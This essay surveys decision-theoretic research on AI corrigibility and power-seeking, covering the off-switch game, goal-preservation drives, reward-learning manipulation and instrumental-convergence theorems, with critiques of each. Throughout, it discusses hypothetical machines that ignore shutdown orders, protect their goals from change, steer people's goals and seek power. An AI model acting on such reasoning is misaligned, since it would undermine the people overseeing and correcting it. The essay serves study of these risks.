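Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which even considerable uncertainty does not help. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal chances, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the machine takes the possible values to be 2 and 54. Both exceed the 1 from the safe alternative and the 0 from shutting down, so no order from the person will change the machine's decision. The machine's position is like holding a call option with a strike price so low that the holder always buys. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and the action is really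 worth −50, but the machine does it anyway. These cases lower the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the others. Hard-wiring the machine to obey a shutdown order solves the problem here, but only if the machine cannot avoid situations in which she can give the order.

Russell's main reply to Yudkowsky is that a machine could be certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero. A machine that starts with weak assumptions would converge on something close to the true goal, and one that got 99.9% of the available value would still serve people far better than they could serve themselves. He adds that "keep observing" is also an action the machine can propose, so it should ask before observing unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

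Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from what people value. The blog post concludes that the two disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The option formula cannot settle this, because it takes the machine's beliefs as given.

Some overconfident machines can be corrected if they interpret people differently. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. The person's shape requires the next block to go at the side. The other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A standard robot assumes that she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal. If it initially gives her shape probability b, a block at the side raises this only to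 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, the result is 1/3, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she cannot prevent this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot assume that she chooses her move partly to inform it. If she puts a block at the side, the robot can infer which shape she wants, because she would have put the block on top to signal the other one. They prove that such a robot can identify the goal after a single move in games where each goal can have its own distinctive action. This addresses the problem of an overconfident prior, but not Yudkowsky's worry about a prior that leaves out the true goal.

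### When the person makes mistakes

So far the person has always known what was good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. For normal beliefs and a person who allows the action with probability π(U), they prove that the gain from deferring is

s² × (average slope of π) − |m| × (probability that she overrules the machine).

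The slope measures how closely her decisions follow U. If she is fully rational, the expression reduces to the earlier formula.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who judges the value of each option with a normally distributed error. Her error in comparing the action with switching off has standard deviation t. The table applies the model to an action with a mean utility of 10. Where the gain is negative, the machine does better by acting without asking.

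| Machine's uncertainty (s) | Gain from deferring, no error | Gain, t = 10 | Gain, t = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | −1.26 | −3.40 |
| 10 | 0.83 | −0.20 | −2.56 |
| 30 | 7.63 | 7.04 | 4.16 |

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a machine will defer to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain about her utility, and that even then it may not defer. In their 1,000 simulations, a machine learned a person's utility from 30 of her noisy choices, and it never deferred if it kept only its single best estimate. Asking may also reduce utility. In the top row of the table, a loss of 0.05 from asking would be enough to stop the machine from consulting even a perfectly rational person.

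More uncertainty can weaken the case for deferring, because a person's mistakes can make the payoff concave. If t is 5 and the machine knows that U is 10, the person will allow the action with a probability of 97.7%, so deferring is worth 9.77. If U is instead equally likely to be 7.5 or 12.5, she will allow it with a probability of 93.3% or 99.4%, and deferring is worth only 9.71. The average of U is still 10, but she wrongly rejects modestly good actions much more often than very good ones. When t is 5, the payoff from deferring is convex only if U is between about −7 and 7. In this case, goal uncertainty works like volatility only if it makes the person's decision a close one.

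A designer cannot avoid these problems just by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a machine that receives a noisy signal of the person's preference. Exaggerating the machine's uncertainty made it more likely to defer, but beyond a certain point also made it less useful, because it gave too little weight to what it had learned. It lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

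Some of a person's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look error-prone to the machine, because she may choose differently each time, and this would make the machine less inclined to defer to her. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that a machine uncertain about which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one. If she has none, there is no U for the value of the option to depend on.

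### When the machine doubts the answer

Even if Alice knows exactly what she wants, Rob may get the wrong answer. The line may be bad, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Neth considers a case in which Rob thinks the hotel's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right. If Rob receives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

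This threshold is so low because Rob is already 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. With the original range of −40 to 60, Rob should ask unless the chance of a wrong answer is above 31%. The threshold rises to 40% with the range of −90 to 110. If the error rate is fixed below one half, the payoff is still convex, so greater uncertainty still favours asking.

In Neth's example, Rob satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem and would never refuse free information. Deferring is different because it gives the option to Alice. Rob then has to do what she seems to say, and it can lose value because it may misread her. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth 39.7. Hearing her answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth 40, because Rob would book no matter what it heard.

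Neth also explains why a machine might not value information. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, but a designer might prefer one that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or that uses ranges of probabilities where evidence is scarce. Such agents sometimes avoid evidence because it might mislead them.

The theorem also assumes the agent is certain it will update its probabilities in the standard way. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sufficiently advanced machine would know that its own updating might go wrong. If it assigns any probability to such an error, it should refuse free information in some decisions.

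One reply is that a machine ought to ignore an answer it has good reason to distrust. Neth agrees if the machine's prior, its belief before it hears the answer, is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior may be just as hard. Neth adds that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the machine's action is irreversible. The argument shows that uncertain machines are not guaranteed to defer, but it does not show how often they would fail to.

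Private information can have a similar effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a machine with information the person lacks should sometimes avoid shutdown, even if she is perfectly rational.

### Deferring without uncertainty

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that researchers have not yet shown that it would be hard to build capable machines that shut down on request when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A machine may have several goals, and some, such as human welfare, could outweigh its reasons to keep running. Thorstad also describes a dog that picks up something unpleasant on a walk and drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but the request changes its preference. This explanation does not require the dog to be unsure whether the thing is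 good to eat.

In a December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which an instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the machine's other goals. Such a machine would stop however certain it was about U, so its willingness to stop would not depend on option value.

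## Goals that change instead of being learned

The machine in the off-switch game judges outcomes by Alice's wishes, so it has no reason to object to what she decides. People often do object to decisions they expect to make later. A man who gave up smoking this morning may be certain that he will want a cigarette tonight, but he does not see that as a reason to keep a packet in the house.

His craving is a changed goal because the present agent does not accept it as the right standard for judging the later choice, whereas the present agent does accept a learned goal, such as the woman's love of gardening. Both kinds of goal can lead to the same choice. The woman might buy the flat because she found gardening dull or because advertisements won her over, so we cannot tell from a forecast of her choice whether she will have learned something.

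### When the menu is no longer a maximum

Kreps's formula contains a maximum because the same taste picks an item and sets its value. Suppose instead that the later self chooses by a utility function v and the present agent judges the result by its own function u. The menu is then worth the average of u over the items the later self might pick, which cannot exceed the utility of the item that u ranks highest. An agent that rejects all its possible later goals therefore never gains by keeping the menu open rather than committing to its present favourite, and it loses whenever its later self would choose something worse.

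Suppose a diner now values steak at 1 and chicken at 0, but with probability p her taste will change and she will pick chicken at dinner. If she judges the meal by her current taste, an open menu is worth 1 − p to her and a commitment to steak is worth 1.

She may not know whether to trust the new taste. Let q be the probability that, if she comes to want chicken, this is a learned goal, so that chicken is truly worth 1 and steak 0. There are three cases:

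- With probability 1 − p she still wants steak. The open menu and the commitment are both worth 1.
- With probability pq she has learned that chicken is better. The open menu is worth 1 and the commitment 0.
- With probability p(1 − q) her taste has merely changed. The open menu is worth 0 and the commitment 1.

The open menu's advantage over the commitment is pq − p(1 − q), or p(2q − 1).

| Chance that the new taste is a learned goal (q) | Advantage of open menu, p = 0.1 | Advantage of open menu, p = 0.5 |
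|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the diner less certain what she will want, and it multiplies every entry by five. Uncertainty sets the size of the advantage, and her endorsement of the later taste sets its sign. (Above one half, a higher p makes her more certain again. If she were sure to learn that chicken is better, the open menu would beat steak by 1, but she could simply commit to chicken.)

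The break-even point is one half only because the stakes are equal. If a learned taste makes chicken better by a, and a changed taste leaves steak better by b, the advantage of keeping the menu open is p[qa − (1 − q)b]. The diner should keep it open only if q is above b/(a + b). If a corrupted choice would be nine times as bad as a missed discovery, she has to be more than 90% confident that a new taste would be learned.

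The argument from Jensen's inequality fails in the same way for the woman choosing a home. Suppose a garden has a weight of 0.7 in her goal today, so the house is worth 70 to her and the flat 30. That weight may change later, but its expected value is 0.7.

| Possible later weights, with equal chances | House alone | Both available, if she accepts the later weight | Both available, if she judges by today's weight |
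|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for certain | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 or 0.8 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.4 or 1 | 70 | 80 | 50 |

In the last column, the menu is worth 70 if her later weight is above one half and 30 if it is below, like a contract that pays extra when a price ends above a threshold. A wider spread of possible later weights can raise the menu's value, as a wider spread of prices can raise the contract's. If she expects advertising to lower her weight to exactly 0.4, she will buy the flat and the menu is worth 30. If the advertising is less predictable and is equally likely to leave her at 0.2 or 0.6, the menu is worth 50, though she would still do better to commit to the house.

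### Binding oneself

The economic study of such conflicts began with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), whose epigraph is Odysseus's order to his crew to tie him up and ignore his pleas. Kreps placed Peter Hammond and Menahem Yaari in the same tradition and contrasted it with his own theory. Agents in that tradition foresee what they will want and do not approve of it.

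In Strotz's model, a person gives less weight to satisfactions that are further away. If the weight falls by the same proportion each month, he will keep to any plan he makes. Otherwise he will usually want to revise it, even if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose he gives full weight to the present month and half weight to all later months, and can have 100 units of utility in June or 150 in July. In January, the June reward counts for 50 and the July reward for 75. When June comes, the June reward counts for 100 and the July reward still counts for 75, so he takes the June reward. In January, leaving the choice open is therefore worth 50 to him, and committing to July is worth 75.

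A person who foresees the problem can precommit or adopt what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

He also thought that people would precommit much more often if they weren't uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, because that uncertainty makes them willing to pay for a wider choice. In the example, suppose an emergency in June, with probability e, would make the June reward worth 300, or 150 as seen from January. The open choice is then worth 50 + 100e, so the person choosing should keep it if e is above one quarter. Uncertainty about the world can therefore make it worth keeping options open, even for someone who distrusts his later self.

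Hammond's *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976) describes a potential addict whose first choice is to try a drug and then stop, whose second is to abstain, and whose last is to become addicted. Once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to continue. Trying it seems to keep his options open, because he could still stop, but his later self will not choose to, so he should abstain.

### The cost of an option one refuses

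The holder of a call option loses nothing by letting it lapse. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes people who are worse off when they have to refuse a tempting option. In the morning, a woman would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. Even if she resists, she may still wish the hamburger had not been on the menu.

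They value a menu at

max(u + v) − max v,

where each maximum is over the items on the menu, u is her ranking when she can commit in advance and v measures temptation. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. With both available, she chooses the vegetarian meal and the menu is worth 10 − 3 = 7. The 3 is the cost of self-control. If the hamburger's temptation rises to 8, she eats it and the menu is worth 12 − 8 = 4, as if there had been nothing else to eat.

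The first maximum in this formula is convex, like an option she holds. The second enters with a minus sign, which makes it concave, like an option she has sold. Dekel and colleagues allow any number of each kind. They call a possible later taste "positive" if satisfying it better can raise the menu's present value and "negative" if doing so can lower it. When the menu's value is a weighted sum over tastes, no taste can be both. They proved that a person's choices between menus of lotteries reveal which tastes are positive and which negative.

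For menus of lotteries over steak and chicken, the weight on the diner's taste for chicken is p(2q − 1). Her choices today would therefore reveal whether she trusts that taste on balance, but not p and q separately. If q were one half, she would choose as if the taste did not exist.

Several negative tastes can reverse the preference for flexibility. Dekel and colleagues imagine someone choosing between menus with a healthy snack and one or two unhealthy ones. Suppose she is equally likely to crave something sweet or salty, always gives in if it is available, and values the healthy snack at 10 and the others at 0. If the menu has only one of the unhealthy snacks, she eats the healthy one half the time, so the menu is worth 5. If it has both, she always gives in, so it is worth 0. Unlike Kreps's diner, she finds the longer menu worse than either shorter one because she does not know what she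 will crave.

Gul and Pesendorfer exclude this case by assuming that a combined menu always ranks between its two parts. They accept that a combined menu can plausibly fall outside that range, but want to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later argued in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that the assumption rules out forms of temptation that may matter in applications.

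### Whether the present self has authority

So far, a loss has meant whatever the present agent judges to be one. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) tests that assumption with the case of a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

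He believes that q is close to 0 and that the commitment is sound. But the promise also covers the case in which he learns something, for instance that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. If his wife were free to judge and could tell a lost ideal from a discovery, she could refuse him if he had lost his ideals and consent if he had learned something. In the diner's terms, a perfect judge would improve on a commitment to steak by pq, which is never negative. At p = q = ½, the judge adds 0.25 to the value of the commitment, while the open menu adds nothing.

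The middle-aged nobleman could object that his younger self had no right to bind him. Strotz takes this objection seriously. "The individual over time is an infinity of individuals," he writes, so a conflict between a person's plans raises the same problems as a conflict between people. He compares the person to a family in which the oldest brother divides the income of an estate and one brother dies each year, the oldest first. Each head of the family could tie up the estate before his successor takes over, but it is unclear why his preferences should prevail. Strotz considers the ethical questions basically unanswered. He suggests trusting people's commitments about the more distant future and worrying about those that bring immediate pleasure but leave them worse off later.

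Gul and Pesendorfer avoid the problem because the preferences in their model do not change. Removing a temptation makes the person unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's model it can help one self and harm another, even when both models predict the same behaviour.

Another answer is to give each past, present and future self a share of the decision. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, illustrate the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's version with Anne. She now prefers travelling to settling down with a child, but would probably prefer settling down if she became a mother. Her past self also wanted a family. Each self values its preferred life at 2 and the other at 1. With weights of 0.1 on the past, 0.6 on the present and 0.3 on the future, travelling scores 1.6 and settling down 1.4. If the present and future weights were 0.4 and 0.5, the scores would reverse.

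The same approach applies to the diner. If she is sure that a taste for chicken would be a changed goal, but gives her later self a weight of w and her present self 1 − w, the open menu's advantage is p(2w − 1). The formula is the same, but w, unlike q, measures how much say her later self should have, and no evidence about the merits of chicken would settle that.

Some experiences make learning and change hard to separate. L. A. Paul, whose work Strohmaier and Messerli discuss, argues that becoming a parent teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and also alters their core preferences. If Anne became a parent, she might come to accept settling down partly because she had learned what it is like and partly because her preferences had changed. Other parents can tell her how likely she is to be glad of her choice, but not how much of that gladness she should now treat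 as learning rather than as a change in her preferences.

### Preserving a goal or preserving options

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that artificial agents will tend to protect their goals from change. He imagines an arsonist altering a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent would then stop collecting books and start destroying them, which is doubly bad by the standard of its original goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) likewise lists "goal-content integrity" among the instrumental goals that many agents would share, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. Bostrom notes exceptions, such as an agent that cares about which goals it has, or one that can win others' trust by adopting new goals.

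This argument conflicts with the advice to keep power for unknown future goals. Suppose the book-loving agent has 100 units of money and can turn each into 0.7 units of value by its present goal today, or 1 unit later. With probability p, its goal will have changed by then and the money will do its present goal no good. Waiting is worthwhile only if 100(1 − p) is more than 70, so p must be below 30%. If the changed agent would use the money to burn books, doing as much harm with each unit as it could have done good, p must be below 15%. The more likely the agent is to acquire a goal it now rejects, the sooner it should spend its power, give it to someone it trusts or put it beyond its own later reach.

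The two recommendations are compatible when the agent's final goal stays fixed and the agent is uncertain only about what would satisfy it. A father who wants whatever is best for his daughter can keep that aim for life and still not know whether she will need money for university or for a workshop. Bostrom restricts his thesis to final goals and expects agents to revise their subordinate goals as they learn. An agent with a fixed final goal therefore has reason to protect that goal and to keep its means flexible.

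If the agent is unsure about the final goal itself, a safeguard that blocks every change of goal also blocks changes the agent would have accepted as learning. For the diner, committing to steak works like such a safeguard, and it is worth doing only if q is below one half.

### Choosing the goal one will have

An ordinary option holder takes the share price as given, but an agent may be able to influence its own later goals and may then steer towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

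Suppose the woman is equally likely to end up caring about a garden or about city life. The best house she can afford would satisfy the first goal to a level of 60, and the best flat would satisfy the second to a level of 90. Her menu is worth 75. If she can make sure that she will care about city life, perhaps by spending every weekend with friends who love it, the same calculation gives 90. She has learned nothing about what is good for her and has no better homes to choose from. (The comparison also assumes that a level of 60 for one goal and 90 for the other are in the same units.)

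*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses artificial agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. Such an agent may steer its learning even when this makes it do worse by every goal it might have. Suppose steering lowers the woman's result by 10 under either goal, from 60 to 50 under the garden goal and from 90 to 80 under the city goal. By making the city goal certain, she still raises the calculated value of her position from 75 to 80.

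Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions cannot change the average of the goals it expects to learn. A mean-preserving spread also requires a fixed average, so the parallel with volatility needs at least this condition, but the condition is not sufficient. Suppose a garden and city life are equally likely to suit the woman. She could find out which one does, but instead she lets a coin toss fix her taste permanently. The average goal is the same either way. In Kreps's formula, the toss is worth as much as the discovery, because she will know her taste when she buys and get what she wants.

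To exclude such cases, Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter condition, "uninfluenceability", under which learning a goal means learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not determine. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Under this condition, the coin toss does not count as learning, because it replaces the facts about what suits the woman with an unrelated outcome.

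A machine that serves people could also influence their goals. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short and openly speculative hackathon paper, proposes measuring people's power by how well they could achieve the various goals they might later choose. It notes that a machine with influence over that choice could make easily satisfied goals more likely. One safeguard it suggests is to limit how fast the probabilities of different goals may change, for example to a certain number of bits of information per year. That limit would also slow honest learning, so it would help most where manipulation changes goals faster than reflection does.

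## An observer's ignorance of an agent's goals

A bank clerk who doesn't know that a customer is saving to sail round the world might still guess that she wants more money, since money helps with most plans. The customer already knows her goal, and only the clerk is unsure of it. Instrumental convergence relies on the claim that most agents sure of their goals would choose power, because that would let an observer predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. This is different from the claim that an agent unsure of its own goals values power.

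The customer gains nothing from being able to open a restaurant with her savings unless she might turn out to want one, and the clerk's ignorance of her goals doesn't make that any more likely.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A goal R is a list of these rewards. A reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ times its full value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let V\*(s) be the highest total discounted reward that the agent can get from state s onwards, given its goal. They define the power of a state as

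POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where E is an average over a probability distribution of goals. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the rewards are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single reward. If the agent can pick one of two states and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. With three states to pick from, it is 3/4.

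Apart from the adjustments for time, POWER is calculated like the value of a menu in Kreps's formula, by taking the best available result under each goal and averaging over goals. POWER is therefore convex in the goal, and a wider spread of goals never lowers it. But the probabilities in Kreps's formula describe the diner's own uncertainty about what she will want, so the average is her expected value. If the probabilities describe an observer's uncertainty instead, the average is no agent's own expected value, because each agent the observer can imagine already knows its goal and values a position by the best result available under that goal alone.

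### Two careers or three

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a post correcting an earlier interpretation of these results, illustrates why this matters with a student who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Because she can also attend college after trade school, trade school leaves three careers open and college only two. If the values of the careers are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, her best available career is worth 3/4 on average if she starts with trade school and 2/3 if she starts with college.

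A student who knows what each career is worth to her will go straight to college if either of the college careers is best, which is true for two goals in three, because trade school would only delay her. Turner and colleagues give the same figures for an abstract version of the example to prove that an action can lead to more power and still be the less likely choice.

A student who will learn the values only after her first step should reason differently. If going on from trade school to college costs her nothing, trade school is worth 1/12 more to her. If it costs her c, she should still start at trade school as long as c is below about 0.14. (This is more than 1/12 because she pays the cost only if she goes on to college.)

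The averages favour trade school because they include the size of the gain under each goal. The third career is the best for one goal in three, and for those goals it beats the better college career by 1/4 on average. Averaged over all goals, this gives the difference of 1/12. A count of goals ignores the size of the gain, so it favours college, as two-thirds of the goals do.

Now let the observer become less certain, so that each career may be worth anything from −1 to 2.

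| Range of career values | Average value of college menu | Average value of trade-school menu | Difference | Chance that a student who knows her goal starts at trade school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| −1 to 2 | 1 | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Each career is still worth 1/2 on average, so this is a mean-preserving spread. It triples the gap between the menus, so a student who doesn't yet know her goal should now accept a detour that loses up to three times as much value. But stretching the range doesn't change which career is best, so the observer's prediction about a student who knows her goal stays the same. Uncertainty works like volatility in its effect on the measured power of the two positions, but not in its effect on how often agents choose the more powerful one.

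The prediction can change if power has a fixed price. Suppose trade school charges a fee worth 0.5 in utility. A student who knows her goal will then go there only if the third career beats both others by more than 0.5. The chance is about 4% with the narrow range and 19% with the wide one, because larger differences more often justify the fee. The chance never exceeds one third, however wide the range. The calculation also assumes that the fee lowers utility by the same amount under every goal, which requires a common unit that goals usually lack.

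### When most goals favour more options

Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. To define "most", they take a goal and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Action A is optimal for most goals, compared with action B, if A is better under at least as many of these rearranged goals as B is, whatever the original goal was.

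Call the actions "large" and "small". The theorem requires that

- the futures open after the large action contain a copy of those open after the small one, meaning that swapping certain pairs of states would turn every future after the small action into a future after the large one; and
- the agent can reach the states that lie beyond these actions only by taking one of them, or an action with the same effect.

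The proof matches each goal that favours the small action with one that favours the large action, by swapping the rewards of the paired states. Goals that favour the small action therefore cannot be a majority. A similar result holds for POWER if the agent cannot return to its starting point after the small action.

The careers example does not meet the copy condition, because a future includes when its events happen. Two careers are open immediately after college, but only one is open immediately after trade school.

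If trade school instead led to three careers of its own and ruled out college, the condition would hold. The menus would still be worth 3/4 and 2/3, but a student who knew her goal would now choose trade school with probability 3/5, since it would lead to three of the five possible careers. The same difference in POWER can therefore occur with a majority favoring either choice, depending on whether the more powerful position offers new destinations or a slower route to the old ones.

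Delays no longer matter for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states, if the sets are suitably separate. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most look nothing like the game's usual score. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would usually prevent people from switching them off if they could. However, the theorem applies to optimal agents in fully observable worlds, and they caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable.

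### Ranking positions by power

To calculate POWER, an observer has to choose a probability distribution over goals. Tarsney asks how much an observer can predict without choosing one. His agents maximize expected utility and are certain their goals will not change. The observer's distribution has to treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of utilities and give zero probability to complete indifference, but it can otherwise take any form.

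An agent's position is the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Under Tarsney's simplest definition of power, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. He proves that an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the more powerful position. It may still choose the less powerful one, because it picks at random when both offer its favourite lottery.

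A stricter definition requires the weaker position's lotteries to lie in the interior of the stronger position's set. An agent in the stronger position could then take any of the weaker position's lotteries and shift a little probability towards any outcome it liked. Suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while another lets the agent raise any one of them to 40% and lower the other two to 30%. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does better in the second position, since it can raise the probability of its favourite. Tarsney proves that whenever this stricter condition holds, an agent chooses more power with probability 1.

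These definitions can compare only positions whose lotteries overlap, so Tarsney also allows the observer to relabel outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do, but inclusion then becomes a weaker guide to what an agent will choose. In his counterexample, one action gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, the second action offers everything the first does and more. But an agent takes it only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and half of all agents do. If the relabelled lotteries lie in the interior, a random agent is again more likely than not to choose more power, though not certain to.

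Inclusion ranks trade school above college as long as becoming an engineer after trade school is as good as becoming one directly. One third of students then strictly prefer trade school, and the rest are indifferent. If half of the indifferent students choose trade school, two thirds of all students start there. But if the detour through trade school makes becoming an engineer even slightly worse, the indifferent students all go straight to college, and the share starting at trade school falls to one third. Inclusion then no longer ranks the two menus, because neither contains the other.

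Tarsney proves that this incompleteness is unavoidable. No ranking of all possible positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose under every distribution he allows. For instance, an agent facing four outcomes might choose between the ability to rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, and the ability to raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

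| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Their utilities have the same variance, so an observer who knew only the variance could not tell which ability an agent would choose.

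The problem matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better, and almost absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the results are more informative about agents with a real chance of dominating the world than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet life.

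### From useful to likely

In his thesis of instrumental convergence, Bostrom argues that because certain means would help most agents, many agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars might help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, the student with a favourite college career has no reason to pay for access to a third career.

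Gallow adds that some definitions make it trivial that power is valuable. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is always worth having, but so is something as minor as free birthday candles. If power instead means having more options, it may not be valuable, because extra options take time to consider and can provoke resentment in people who have fewer.

Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative. His definitions do not refer to the agent's own ends. If one position is more powerful in the interior sense, every agent with preferences among the outcomes will not only prefer it but also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. The definitions also cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, which it could usually have produced alive by doing nothing. Free information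 never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney grants that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or the interior condition, because most actions close off some options. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which is useful even though information is almost never free.

Gallow also tests the thesis directly by giving every possible world a random utility and asking what the agent would choose. The worlds include the agent's own choices, so the agent may care how it gets something as well as what it gets. In a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the actions are. With three or more actions, the agent is biased towards those that leave less to chance.

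Suppose that one action has a certain outcome and each of two others is a coin toss between two outcomes. All five outcomes are different, and their utilities are independent draws from the same normal distribution. A coin toss averages two utilities, so its value is less likely to be extreme than the certain action's. The certain action has about a 37% chance of being the best of the three, compared with 32% for each coin toss. The observer is less sure of the certain action's value than of the others', and this difference affects the prediction. Doubling the spread of all five utilities would not change the percentages.

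Gallow finds two more biases, one towards preserving present desires and one towards actions that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its desires. As an example of the second bias, an agent that can take one of ten prizes, offered on successive days, will probably let the first one go, since there is a 90% chance that it prefers a later one. But more choices need not mean more power or safety. Gallow imagines a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette that, if the agent survives, leads to the same choice again. The bias towards later choices then favours roulette. Plans for gaining power may be more numerous than other plans but also less predictable, and Gallow does not know which bias would prevail in a real decision.

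In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks whose uncertainty the theorems of Turner and colleagues describe. An agent acts on its own probabilities, which already cover anything it doesn't know about its rewards, so the number of rearrangements of those rewards that would favour another action makes no difference to it. That number matters only to an observer who thinks the agent could easily have had one of the rearranged goals, and designers do not pick goals by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

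Counting also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between the states in Dreamland, but then the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do.

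Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent's other goals may outweigh its wish for power, just as they may outweigh its reasons to keep running. Thorstad, for example, has uses for money but would not rob a bank to get it. Predicting that artificial agents would disempower humanity requires showing that they would want power enough to accept that result. The 2026 sequel, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a thesis that strong.

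Tarsney does not claim to have shown this either, or that the goals of real artificial agents will be anything like random. He adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Power comes at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and will not give way.

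## Losses the agent cannot walk away from

Unlike the holder of a call option, agents often face losses they cannot refuse, such as falling ill or losing a job. Whether volatility is still good for an agent depends on how large these losses are, how much the agent minds them, and how other people respond to the risk.

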